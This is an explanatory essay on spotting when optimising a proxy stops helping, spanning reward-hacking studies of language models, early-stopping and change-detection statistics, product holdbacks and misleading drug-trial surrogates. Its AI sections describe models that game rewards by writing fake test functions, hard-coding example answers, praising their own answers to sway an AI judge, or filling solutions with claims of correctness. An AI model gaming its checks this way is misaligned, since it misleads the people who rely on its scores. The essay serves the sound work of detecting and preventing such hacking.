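A team that cannot locate the threshold might instead keep n large but not always take the top-scoring answer. Soft best-of-n does this by drawing one of the n candidates at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked. HedgeTune can also tune how strongly the draw favours high scores.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested this on a simulated robot. At each decision, a vision-language-action model used camera images and a written instruction to propose up to 75 movements. A checking program simulated each one briefly and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers then put errors into the checker. One version misjudged the positions of objects by about 10 centimetres, and two others underestimated or overestimated how strongly the arm responded.

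Over all 60 tasks, the robot finished safely in 43.8 per cent of attempts when it used the first movement proposed. Choosing among 75 movements raised this to 49.8 per cent with a perfect checker and 47.0 per cent with the faulty ones, so the search still helped on average. Considering more candidates clearly made results worse only in groups of tasks that the researchers picked out after seeing the results. In the hardest tasks involving people, with the checker that overestimated the arm's response, safe completion fell from 82 per cent with 30 candidates to 70 per cent with 75. It fell by a similar amount when the researchers ran more attempts.

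| Fault in the checker | Safe completion, top score of 75 | Safe completion, best soft setting |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Object positions wrong | 44.5% | 45.8% |

These gains are modest and probably somewhat overstated. Each figure comes from 600 attempts, so if the attempts were independent, the difference between two figures has a standard error of nearly 3 points. The soft setting in each row is the best of four that the researchers tried on the same tasks. That setting differs from row to row, so someone who did not know which fault the checker had would not know which setting to use.

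Khattar and colleagues also tried to correct the checker by changing its weights on safety and progress. For the two faults in the arm's response, they fitted the weights on true scores from three tasks and tested them on the other 57. Safe completion rose slightly under one fault, from 52.3 to 53.9 per cent, but fell under the other, from 54.2 to 48.8 per cent, and safety violations became more common there. True scores from three tasks were evidently not enough to correct the checker on the rest.

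### Simulating a training run before starting it

Reinforcement learning is harder to predict from a single graded sample, because the model changes as it trains. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses earlier runs instead. The researchers collected 325 runs in which language models learned to solve programming problems, using about 9,000 GPU hours, and recorded the models' behaviour at every step. Each run contained one of two deliberate loopholes. In the first, the prompt mentioned a function that would test the solution but did not show it, so a model could write its own version that accepted any solution. In the second, a model could earn full reward by hard-coding the answers to the examples in the prompt.

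They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks. Models that hacked more often before training did not reliably reach onset sooner. Onset varied with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts at each problem, and it differed between repeated runs of the same recipe.

SimHack simulates the probabilities that the language model will answer each problem correctly, hack it, or do neither, rather than the model itself. At each step, it draws attempts from these probabilities, then updates them based on the rewards. The earlier runs determine the size of the updates, including how much a successful hack on one problem raises the probability of hacking on others. Repeating the simulation gives a range of possible onset times.

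In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack on ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and predicted onset for a model with 4 billion, under eight training recipes. Before predicting, they sampled the larger model's answers to each problem, but they used no data from its training. They compared 100 simulated runs per recipe with real ones. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3 per cent on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onset across recipes was 0.85. Predicting from five real runs of the same recipe gave an error of 23.5 per cent and a correlation of 0.67. The simulations could do better because the median of only five runs is noisy.

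For the recipe with the lowest learning rate, both methods had an error of exactly zero, probably because hacking never reached onset, in which case the researchers counted the last step as the onset. Excluding that recipe raises SimHack's average error to 12.9 per cent. With only eight recipes, a correlation of 0.85 is also compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.97.

Stopping at the predicted median is risky because about half of all runs reach onset before it. A more cautious choice is the 20th percentile, the step by which only a fifth of runs have reached onset. SimHack estimated that percentile with an error of 0.079, barely better than the 0.083 from five real runs, and it did worse than the real runs for three of the eight recipes.

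Onset also differs from the turning point. Suppose correct solutions rise to 45 per cent of attempts while hacks are at 10 per cent, then fall to 30 per cent by the time hacks reach 50 per cent. The true objective peaks well before onset, so a team that stops just before onset stops too late. If the early hacks replaced only failed attempts, the turning point would come later.

SimHack may be more useful for choosing a training recipe than for choosing when to stop. Deng and colleagues used it to select four new orderings of the training problems, then tested them in real runs. Hacking began 96.6 per cent later on average than with four standard orderings, and the share of correct solutions before then was 4.7 per cent higher in relative terms. The ten small runs used about as much compute as three runs of the larger model, so simulation saves compute when a team has more than a few recipes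 to compare. The method in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) forecasts hacking some tens of steps ahead by probing the model, but only once the run is under way.

All these predictions concern detectable hacking through loopholes the researchers already knew about. They identified hacks by checking attempts against hidden tests, but a team facing an unknown loophole would not have tests designed for it. The main test of the predictions used the same loophole and pool of problems as the fitting. For the second loophole, they refitted the simulator on runs containing that loophole. Their results therefore support applying an estimate from a small model to a larger one of the same family, but not from one loophole to another.

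### What has to stay the same

Some changes between runs seem to affect the turning point less than one might expect. The SimHack result is one example. Gao and colleagues provide another, having found that the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. They tested only those two sizes, but both findings suggest that a team can learn something useful from runs that use little compute.

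A change of optimisation method is more serious. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same damage. A limit of 4 nats estimated from best-of-n would therefore stop reinforcement learning much too early. The two methods looked more alike when they measured optimisation pressure by the proxy score, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold reward.

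Even a change in how the proxy receives its input can move the threshold. Gui and colleagues had a language model write 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, then scored those answers with the same reward model in two formats. When the reward model received both the question and the answer, accuracy showed no clear fall up to n = 256. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256. Hiding the question but keeping the usual conversation layout produced no clear fall, so missing information doesn't fully explain the drop. A team that changes a prompt template should probably estimate its threshold again.

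The estimate also has to cover the amount of pressure the team intends to use. Suppose a proxy is wrong only about the top 0.1 per cent of answers. By a bound that Gui and colleagues proved, the flaw can change the expected score by at most 3 per cent of its range at n = 32, but by up to 63 per cent at n = 1,000. A team that tested only up to 32 draws could easily miss the flaw. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of answers tested. The successful prediction from n = 1,000 to 60,000 is a partial counterexample, but it covered only one family of models, and their curve had no hidden bend.

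The hardest condition to check is that the scores treated as true are accurate. Most of these experiments used a program or a set of tests as the gold reward. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up omits any gap between what graders choose and what people want, such as when graders prefer answers that only appear to do what they asked. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) replaces the artificial gold reward with repeated human ratings, but this gap remains. If the graders and the proxy both score confident answers too highly, the estimated turning point will come too late.

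Gao and colleagues also expected their curves to fail for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which their 2022 models could not do. Earlier runs of a weaker system would not show that behaviour. If the next run differs from earlier ones in capability, data or format, a team should start measuring again well before the predicted turning point.

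## Watching a separate measure while the optimisation runs

A team can look for the turning point directly during a run. Before starting, it reserves a checking measure that the optimiser never uses. It reads this measure at regular intervals, saves a copy of the model whenever the reading is the best so far, and stops after k declines in a row. Unlike a school, which cannot return its pupils to an earlier state, the team can then restore the best saved copy, so stopping late wastes only computing time.

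### Early stopping against overfitting

Machine-learning researchers have long used this procedure to limit overfitting. In the simplest version, described in Prechelt's *Early Stopping* (1998), they reserve about a third of the training examples as a validation set. They train on the rest, measure the validation error every few epochs (passes through the training data), and stop the first time it rises.

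Real validation error curves are too jagged for stopping at the first rise to work reliably. One of Prechelt's had 16 local minima before serious overfitting began at about epoch 400, and its lowest point came at epoch 205. But training until epoch 400 took about seven times as long as stopping soon after the first deep minimum, at epoch 45, and lowered the validation error by only 1.1 per cent.

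Prechelt compared 14 stopping rules on 1,296 training runs covering 12 problems. Some rules checked the validation error every five epochs and stopped training once it had risen at several checks in a row. In the table, the best rule for a run is the one that reached the lowest validation error soonest.

| Rises in a row before stopping | Training time, relative to the best rule | Test error above the best rule's | Runs in which it found the lowest validation error |
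|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 | 5.5% | 59% |
| 3 | 1.01 | 2.6% | 63% |
| 4 | 1.24 | 2.0% | 67% |
| 6 | 1.79 | 1.2% | 74% |
| 8 | 2.49 | 1.0% | 76% |

Waiting for a third rise halved the excess error and took about a quarter more training. Waiting longer than that brought very little further improvement. These were small networks, and the later minima in their error curves were seldom much lower than the first. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) notes that in large models validation error can rise and fall several times, so even a real decline in quality may be temporary.

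### What the check has to have in common with the objective

A validation set works well because its examples come from the same population as those the model will meet in use, and because the error on those examples is what the user cares about. The validation error then differs from the true error only by chance, and a larger set reduces the difference. The method is less reliable when the examples are unrepresentative. One of Prechelt's data sets was split by date instead of at random, and the rules that stopped once the validation error had risen by a fixed percentage did badly on it.

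A measure used to check a proxy should be kept out of the optimisation and should not share the proxy's mistakes, but it is easy to meet only the first requirement. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) describes a language model trained on scores from an AI judge and checked on held-out questions scored by the same judge. The held-out scores rose along with the training scores, which is good evidence that the model had not simply memorised its training questions. However, the judge's mistakes affect both sets of scores, so comparing them gives no evidence about those mistakes. The developers therefore do not treat the judge's reliability as settled.

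A different test may share the judge's weakness too. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on an AI judge's scores plus a bonus for one irrelevant habit, such as praising its own answer. In one run that rewarded self-praise, the model's score on a test of following instructions fell from 31.7 before training to 23.7. Its score on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by another AI model, went from 10.3 to 10.5. A team watching Arena-Hard would have missed the decline, and might even have preferred this model to one trained without the bonus, which scored 33.3 on instructions but 8.5 on Arena-Hard. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's grader gave higher scores for the same habits as the biased judge.

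A separate measure can catch a severe failure. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems. The reward was the probability that an evaluator, here the model itself, would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to over 90, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to fill its solutions with stock assertions that the answer must be right. Because the problems have known numerical answers, measuring accuracy on a held-out sample would have revealed the collapse. Rentschler and Roberts note that using this measure to decide when to stop would have avoided the damage.

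Averaging the rewards from four evaluator models did not prevent the collapse, because the model found phrases that most of them accepted. Showing the evaluator the true answer to 1 per cent of the training problems prevented the collapse with only a slight loss of accuracy. A team with some trusted answers may benefit from using a few in the reward, as long as it keeps others back for the check.

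### How often noise looks like a decline

Suppose the true objective has levelled off, and each reading equals its true value plus independent noise. Then k declines in a row require k + 1 readings in descending order. All orders are equally likely, so the probability of this at a given point is 1/(k + 1)!, which is one in six for two declines and one in 24 for three. The probability that it happens somewhere in a run is higher, because a run has many such points.

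| Declines in a row, k | Chance at a given point | Chance somewhere in 10 readings | Chance somewhere in 20 readings | Average readings until a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 6 | 77% | 97% | 8 |
| 3 | 1 in 24 | 23% | 47% | 30 |
| 4 | 1 in 120 | 4% | 11% | 144 |

More accurate readings reduce false alarms only when the curve is still rising. On a flat curve only the order of the readings matters, which is equally random whether the noise is large or small. If the true objective gains one standard deviation of the noise between readings, the chance of two declines in a row at a given point drops from one in six, the figure for a flat curve, to about one in 64. Doubling the number of questions in each reading makes the same gain larger relative to the noise, so false alarms become rarer still.

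Stopping on a plateau does no harm if the plateau lasts. It is costly only if the objective would have started to rise again.

A larger k also delays the alarm. The earliest possible stop comes k readings after the best one, and noise usually makes it later. Even if quality falls by one standard deviation between readings, the first two readings after the peak will both show a decline only 54 per cent of the time. With k = 2, a team that reads its check every 5 per cent of the run will overshoot the best reading by at least 10 per cent of the run, and a team that reads it every 15 per cent will overshoot by at least 30 per cent.

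Many teams instead use a patience rule, which stops after a set number of readings without a new best. The rule's effect depends on which measure is watched. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets and compared each selected checkpoint with the best one in the run. One of their target scores was macro-F1, a classification measure that weights every class equally. The table gives the relative shortfall from the best checkpoint's score that only one case in 20 exceeded.

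| Checking measure | Choosing from the full run | Stopping after 20 epochs without a new best |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1, the target itself | 17% | 43% |
| Cross-entropy, the training loss | 31% | 34% |

The target was better than the smoother measure for ranking finished checkpoints but worse for deciding when to stop. This is probably because macro-F1 changes only when an example's predicted class changes, so it can stay the same while the network is improving, and the stopping rule counted a tie as a failure to improve. A patience of 20 epochs was also very short for runs of up to 20,000. A team could instead stop on the smoother measure and then use the target to choose among the saved checkpoints, a combination that Apicella and colleagues suggest for future work.

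### Adding up small declines

Counting declines ignores their size and everything before the last few readings. If quality drops once and stays low, only one comparison between readings shows the drop. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, gives a simple form. Each reading adds to the total its shortfall from the expected value, in standard deviations, minus a fixed allowance. If the total goes below zero, it is reset to zero. The allowance is usually half the size of the fall one wants to detect.

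Suppose a model's accuracy has settled at 70 per cent, each reading has a standard error of 2 points, and the team wants to detect a 2-point fall. The allowance is then 0.5 standard errors, and the team raises the alarm when the total passes 5 standard errors.

| Reading | 68 | 69 | 67 | 68 | 66 | 67 | 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall in standard deviations | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
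| Running total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

The alarm sounds at the seventh reading. A rule that requires two declines in a row would not have triggered by then, because every second reading went up.

With these settings, according to the statistical software company JMP, CUSUM gives a false alarm about once in 465 readings and detects a fall of one standard deviation after about 10. A Shewhart chart, which tests each reading separately, gives a false alarm once in 370 readings and takes 44 to detect the same fall. For a fall of three standard deviations, the Shewhart chart is slightly faster, taking 2 readings while CUSUM takes 2.6.

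There is a theoretical limit to how far any method can improve on this, which Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) review in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*. When false alarms are rare, a method that averages A readings between them has a worst-case average detection delay of at least about (log A)/D, where D is the KL divergence of the readings after the change from those before it. CUSUM comes close to this limit when both distributions are known. For normal noise and a fall of δ standard deviations, D is δ²/2. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds about 5 readings to the delay for a fall of one standard deviation, and about 18 for a fall of half a standard deviation.

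By the same formula, grading four times as many answers at each reading halves the noise, so a fall of one standard deviation becomes a fall of two. By JMP's figures, CUSUM then needs 4 readings instead of 10. In a run with only ten readings, this could decide whether the alarm arrives in time.

CUSUM is harder to apply to a turning point than to a factory, because the score of a model that is still improving has no fixed expected value. The team should not use the best reading so far as the expected value, because on a flat curve the best of ten readings is too high by 1.5 standard deviations on average. The total would then climb by about 1 per reading and set off a false alarm after about five readings. The team should instead grade the best checkpoint again on fresh questions and use that score, or use a forecast from earlier runs.

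The theory also assumes a sudden change. If quality peaks smoothly instead, it falls very slowly at first, so any method will detect the decline late. For the same reason, the delay does little harm until the decline steepens.

### A simulated test of decline counting

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, tested a decline-counting rule on a simulated computing platform shared by several customers. About 80 per cent of the 200 jobs in the main experiment trained a language model against a reward model, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In roughly 60 per cent of these runs, the evaluation score peaked between 55 and 75 per cent of the way through and then fell. In the rest, it rose until the end. The rule, also called EvalStop, checked the score every 15 per cent of the run and stopped the run after two declines in a row.

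The researchers compared it with two other rules. One stopped every RLHF run at a fixed point, either 50 or 65 per cent of the way through, and the other stopped a run when the training loss levelled off.

| Stopping rule | Hacking runs stopped | Share of stops that were correct | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two declines in the evaluation score | 99.3% | 98.3% | 1.5% |
| Fixed point | 100% | 57.1% | 64.5% |
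| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 57.0% | 24.7% |

The training loss levelled off at about the same stage in healthy and hacking runs, so watching it was no better for finding hacking runs than picking runs at random. A random pick would have found one about 57 per cent of the time, because that was the share of all the RLHF runs that were hacking.

The false-alarm column makes the fixed rule look better than it was. The rule stopped every healthy RLHF run, but its false-alarm rate is 64.5 per cent rather than 100 because the calculation includes other kinds of job, which the rule never stopped. If we count only healthy RLHF runs, EvalStop's rate rises just slightly, from 1.5 to a little over 2 per cent.

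EvalStop found nearly all the hacking runs, but not early enough to save much computing. It saved only 9.9 per cent of the planned total, and the share spent after a run's peak fell from 34.5 to 26.9 per cent. With a reading every 15 per cent of the run, a run that peaks at 60 per cent will not show two declines until it is 90 per cent complete. Readings every 5 per cent raised the saving to 24 per cent. Readings every 30 per cent reduced it to 0.7 per cent, because readings at only 30, 60 and 90 per cent leave hardly any time for two declines after the peak.

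Frequent readings also give noise more chances to cause a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many healthy runs the 5 per cent schedule stopped, so the 24 per cent saving may come partly from stopping healthy runs. Similarly, at k = 1 the rule stopped 127 jobs when only about 92 were hacking, so at least 35 of the stops were mistakes. At k = 4 it stopped just two jobs, because so few readings remained after the peak.

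The main reservation about the simulation is that its evaluation score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, so the score cannot be gamed or share a flaw with the reward model. The experiment therefore tests the rule against noise but assumes the checking measure is sound. When the researchers increased the standard deviation of the noise to 0.12, on a scale where hacking runs lost between 0.10 and 0.30 after their peak, EvalStop found 70 per cent of the hacking runs, and 81 per cent of its stops were correct. Healthy runs in the simulation also never levelled off. If one had levelled off for its last four readings, noise would have produced two successive declines 29 per cent of the time.

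Zhang and colleagues say the main validation still missing is a replay of real training records. Some evidence from real runs supports their approach. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, hacking began between steps 68 and 478 in six runs and did not appear in two others, so no fixed stopping point would have suited all eight. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that stopping runs of a 7-billion-parameter model when a separate detector signalled hacking gave better results than a KL penalty, as judged by GPT-4.

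### Wearing out the check

Just choosing the checkpoint with the best validation score makes the validation set a less reliable measure, because the best score is partly luck. *path_boost* (2026), the documentation of a software package, therefore tells users to report accuracy on a separate test set that was not used for training or stopping. The validation set becomes even less reliable when a team uses each result to decide what to try next.

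A team that sees its score on a check after each attempt can raise that score without doing any better on new questions. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the check has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the team submits 100 sets of random guesses. The best set will score about 54 per cent by luck, but the team can get a higher score by combining all the sets. It reverses the answers in every set that scored below half, then answers each question by majority vote. The combined answers will score about 60 per cent on the check but only about 50 per cent on new questions. With 400 sets, the score on the check would be about 69 per cent. No honest team works like this, but a team that keeps every change that raised the score and drops every change that lowered it is doing something similar, less efficiently.

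Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt used an attack of this kind in 2015 to motivate the Ladder, a method for running competition leaderboards. The Ladder announces a new score only if it beats the previous best by more than a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. The team in the example would learn almost nothing from its random guesses, because hardly any would produce a new announcement. Ignoring constants and a slowly growing logarithm, the upper limit the Ladder guarantees on its error with n questions is about 1 divided by the cube root of n. For 1,000 questions that is 10 percentage points, much larger than the ordinary sampling error of 1.6 points, so the guarantee is most useful for large checks.

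The Ladder never reports a decline, so a team can't use it with a stopping rule that counts declines. A patience rule still works, because the team can see how many readings have passed without a new best.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed another remedy in the same year, the reusable holdout. The team can query the reserved data only through an algorithm. When the team asks how well a model does, the algorithm compares the model's scores on the training data and the reserved data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the reserved data. If they differ, it returns the reserved score with random noise added and deducts from a budget. When the budget runs out, the team needs new data. The team can make a very large number of queries as long as few of them expose a difference between the scores.

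This method works better against overfitting than against a faulty proxy. Training and validation scores measure the same thing on different examples, so they normally agree. A reward model's score and a human grade measure different things and may disagree at every reading, which would soon use up the budget. Neither remedy corrects a check that is consistently wrong in one direction, because both protect only against fitting chance features of a particular sample.

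For most teams, the easiest protection is to limit how much of each result is shared. The person choosing when to stop needs only a single number, and the people redesigning the model don't need to see it. A team can also divide its graded questions into batches and retire each batch after a few runs. This makes the check last longer, but smaller batches are noisier and cause more false alarms. It may not be worth doing where reuse has done little harm, as with ImageNet.

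### Guardrails and holdback groups

The same problem arises outside model training, when companies test changes to a website or an app on their users. Schultzberg's *When Proxy Metrics Break* describes the practice at Spotify. The company often wants to improve long-term retention (whether people keep using the service). Retention takes months to measure, so teams use faster signals, such as how many songs people mark as liked.

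Each experiment has success metrics, which the team is trying to raise, and guardrail metrics, which must stay within set limits. A guardrail is a checking measure with the stopping point fixed in advance. If a new feature raises engagement but makes the app slower than the limit allows, the team does not release it. Guardrails catch only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to list. They would not catch the failure that Schultzberg reports having seen, because nothing got worse during the experiment. Teams raised a proxy by 20 per cent and later found that the long-term metric had barely moved, because the extra clicks were a weaker sign of long-term improvement than the earlier ones.

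To catch that kind of failure, Spotify often releases a successful change to 90 per cent of users and leaves the other 10 per cent on the old version for several weeks. It can then compare the two groups on something closer to the real goal, such as retention after six weeks. The comparison also helps with a problem Neth raised, that a fall may have an unrelated cause, because a holiday or a competitor's launch affects both groups alike. A school could get the same benefit by leaving one randomly chosen class on its old timetable.

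The small group limits what the comparison can detect. If the test covers a million users and 60 per cent of them normally stay, the difference in retention between the groups has a standard error of 0.16 percentage points. The company will usually notice an effect of about half a point, but it would miss a change that lowered retention by 0.1 points. Twenty such changes could each pass their own test and together lower retention by 2 points. To measure their combined effect, the company would have to withhold all the changes from the same group, which means giving some users an outdated product for much longer.

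Schultzberg gives no figures for how often a holdback has overturned an earlier result, so his account is better evidence of what a large company does than of how well the practice works. He also points out an obstacle that better statistics would not remove, which is that companies often judge teams by the quarter, and the people who made the change may be working on something else by the time the long-term data arrive.

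## When the true outcome arrives late: evidence from medicine and schools

Drug trials often run for years so that researchers can see patients' long-term outcomes, and some school systems can compare their main test with a second one. Both fields therefore have measurements of a proxy and of something closer to the true objective.

A *surrogate endpoint*, such as a cholesterol level, is a medical proxy for an outcome patients care about, such as living longer. In three large trials, treatment improved the surrogate endpoint, but more of the treated patients died.

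### Better readings, more deaths

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and those who have more of them are about four times as likely to die. In the 1980s doctors began prescribing drugs that suppressed these beats, although earlier trials had not shown that such drugs saved lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did. DeMets and Friedman explain in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that researchers first tried up to three drugs on each patient. If a drug removed at least 80 per cent of the abnormal rhythm, the patient entered the main trial and was randomly given either that drug or a placebo. Everyone in the main trial had therefore already responded to a drug, as measured by the proxy of extra heartbeats. The *Preliminary report* (1989) found that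 two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, more than doubled the risk of death within an average of ten months.

The ILLUMINATE trial tested torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug that raises HDL, or "good" cholesterol. All 15,067 patients took a standard cholesterol drug, and half of them also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72 per cent and LDL, or "bad" cholesterol, had fallen by 25 per cent. The researchers had planned to follow patients for about four and a half years, but Pfizer ended the trial in December 2006 because more patients had died in the torcetrapib group than in the comparison group.

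The third trial, ACCORD, studied blood sugar control in 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. Doctors track blood sugar with glycated haemoglobin, which reflects the average level over the past two or three months. In earlier observational studies, each extra percentage point was associated with 12 to 14 per cent more deaths. *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (ACCORD Study Group, 2008) reports that half of the patients aimed for a level below 6 per cent and the rest for 7.0 to 7.9 per cent. Within a year, the median levels were 6.4 and 7.5 per cent. The death rate was 22 per cent higher in the group with the lower target, whereas it should have been about 12 or 13 per cent lower if the earlier association had reflected cause and effect.

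| Trial | Surrogate endpoint | Deaths, treated group | Deaths, comparison group | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | Abnormal rhythm cut by at least 80% | 56 of 730 | 22 of 725 | 10 months (average) |
| ILLUMINATE | HDL up 72% | 82 of about 7,500 | 51 of about 7,500 | 18 months (median) |
| ACCORD | Glycated haemoglobin 6.4%, against 7.5% | 257 of 5,128 | 203 of 5,123 | 3.5 years (average) |

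These trials are famous because the surrogate misled people, so they cannot show how often surrogates do so. They also do not locate a turning point. Patients in another diabetes trial, ADVANCE, also reached a median of 6.4 per cent, and *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* reports 7 per cent fewer deaths among them, a difference that could easily be chance. They had started from 7.2 per cent, compared with 8.1 in ACCORD, and far fewer of them had episodes of severe low blood sugar. The harm in ACCORD may have come from how fast doctors lowered blood sugar, or from the drugs they used, rather than from the level patients reached. The ACCORD researchers looked for the cause but did not find it.

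### Why doctors could not see it for themselves

Suppose a doctor had treated 20 patients like those in CAST for ten months. At the trial's rates, an average of 1.5 would have died on the drugs and 0.6 without them. No doctor could notice a difference that small, especially among heart attack survivors, some of whom are expected to die anyway. Detecting it took a large group of similar patients who were randomly assigned not to get the drugs.

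If ACCORD had compared its patients with past records instead of a control group, intensive treatment would have looked like a success. Both groups died at lower rates than similar patients in earlier studies, probably because people who join trials tend to be healthier and get closer attention. Pfizer said that overall mortality in ILLUMINATE was also lower than expected.

CAST had no control group in its first weeks. Every patient took a drug while researchers looked for one that worked, so they could not tell whether the drugs were causing deaths. After dropping encainide and flecainide, they continued with the third drug, moricizine, which had shown a small trend towards benefit. This time they also gave some patients a placebo during the first two weeks. In those two weeks, 17 patients on moricizine died suddenly, compared with three on the placebo.

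Random assignment is of little use if researchers then focus on the wrong outcome. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a small trial of another rhythm drug, lorcainide. Within six weeks, nine of the 48 patients given the drug had died, compared with one of the 47 given a placebo. But among the patients who could still be measured, only 8 per cent of those on lorcainide had severe rhythm problems, compared with 38 per cent of those on the placebo. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was effective against abnormal rhythms and pointed out that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival. The paper notes that many patients were missing from the rhythm comparison. If the patients with the worst rhythms were the ones who died, some of the improvement in the surrogate may have come from their deaths.

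Even ACCORD's primary outcome would not have revealed the harm. It was the number of patients who had a non-fatal heart attack, had a non-fatal stroke or died from cardiovascular causes, and this was slightly lower in the intensive group (352) than in the other group (371). Intensive treatment reduced non-fatal heart attacks but increased cardiovascular deaths, and the outcome counted both equally. The monitoring committee saw the harm because it also tracked deaths from any cause.

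ILLUMINATE did provide an earlier but ambiguous warning. Torcetrapib raised blood pressure, which Pfizer disclosed in October 2006 while defending the drug. But the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) notes that patients whose blood pressure rose more were less likely to die than those whose pressure rose less. Stopping the trial because of blood pressure would have been the right decision, but possibly for the wrong reason. *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data* (2025) looks for better warnings in blood that 494 of the patients gave three months into treatment. Half of these patients were chosen because they later died or had a serious cardiovascular event. A search like this can find a useful warning sign for the next drug of the same type, but only after somebody has observed the harm.

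### Looking repeatedly without fooling oneself

Researchers usually examine a trial's results several times before it ends, in what they call *interim analyses*. Each look is a chance to stop harm early and also a chance to be wrong. Statisticians express the second risk with a P value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatment had no effect. A committee that looks once and acts on any P below 0.05 has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. With five equally spaced looks, the chance rises to about 14 per cent, and with ten, to about 19. The difference between two groups wanders up and down by luck as results accumulate, and a committee that keeps looking is more likely to catch it at an extreme. (The risk would be higher still if the looks were independent, but each one includes all the earlier data.)

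The *Haybittle–Peto boundary* deals with this by requiring a P value below 0.001 to stop at any interim look, while keeping the final threshold at about 0.05. Four interim looks then add at most 0.4 percentage points to the chance of a false alarm. The rule is easy to state in advance. In *When (Not) to Stop a Clinical Trial for Benefit* (2005), Pocock prefers it to more complex rules, but he would not apply it when only a few patients have died or fallen ill.

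His reason is that a trial that stops at a boundary has usually reached it partly by luck, much as the best of 20 checkpoints usually owes part of its score to luck. Pocock discusses a review of trials that had stopped early for benefit, in which the median number of events was 66. To be convincing at the 0.001 level, those events would have to split about 46 to 20, a reduction in risk of more than half, which few treatments achieve.

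The CHARM trials tested the drug candesartan in 7,599 people with heart failure. At the fourth interim look, 260 patients on the drug had died and 339 on the placebo, a difference that crossed the 0.001 boundary for stopping, but the committee decided to carry on. By the end, 886 patients on the drug had died and 945 on the placebo, a reduction of 9 per cent that narrowly missed ordinary statistical significance. After the fourth look, slightly more patients died on the drug than on the placebo (626 against 606), though more patients on the drug were still alive then and so at risk.

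Committees need less evidence to stop a trial for harm, since waiting can hurt patients. ILLUMINATE's committee reviewed deaths every month and had agreed to act if the P value fell below 0.01. In late October it told Pfizer that the trial could go on. On 1 December it saw 82 deaths in the torcetrapib group and 51 in the comparison group, as Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program* (2006) reports. By a simple calculation, the P value would not have fallen below 0.01 if the torcetrapib group had had two fewer deaths. On 30 November, Pfizer told investors that the drug would greatly benefit patients. Pfizer had no access to the results until 2 December, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007), so its enthusiasm could not influence the committee's decision.

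### How CAST nearly stopped on bad data

The researchers who designed CAST intended to test only whether the drugs helped. Three months before the first patient joined, the trial's monitoring board met and asked for a second, equally strict boundary in case the drugs did harm, though no one expected to need it.

In September 1988 the board saw its first results. It had chosen to remain partly blind, so the tables referred only to Drug X and Drug Y. Three of 576 patients in one group had died suddenly, as had 19 of 571 in the other. If the drugs had no effect, a split that uneven would occur about once in 1,200 trials. But the numbers were small, the trial was about long-term use, and the board decided not to find out which group was which. It planned to meet again in six months.

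DeMets and Friedman point out that those figures would have crossed the boundary for harm, but that they were wrong because clinics had not yet reported all the deaths. The complete count for that date was 10 against 22, which would not have crossed the boundary. Chance would produce such a split about once in 20 trials. If the board had stopped the trial on the earlier figures, its evidence would have weakened as the missing reports arrived. The trend continued, and in March 1989 the board learned which group was taking the drugs. In April, after staff had checked the records and searched for missing deaths, it stopped both drugs. Only 15 per cent of the expected events had occurred by then.

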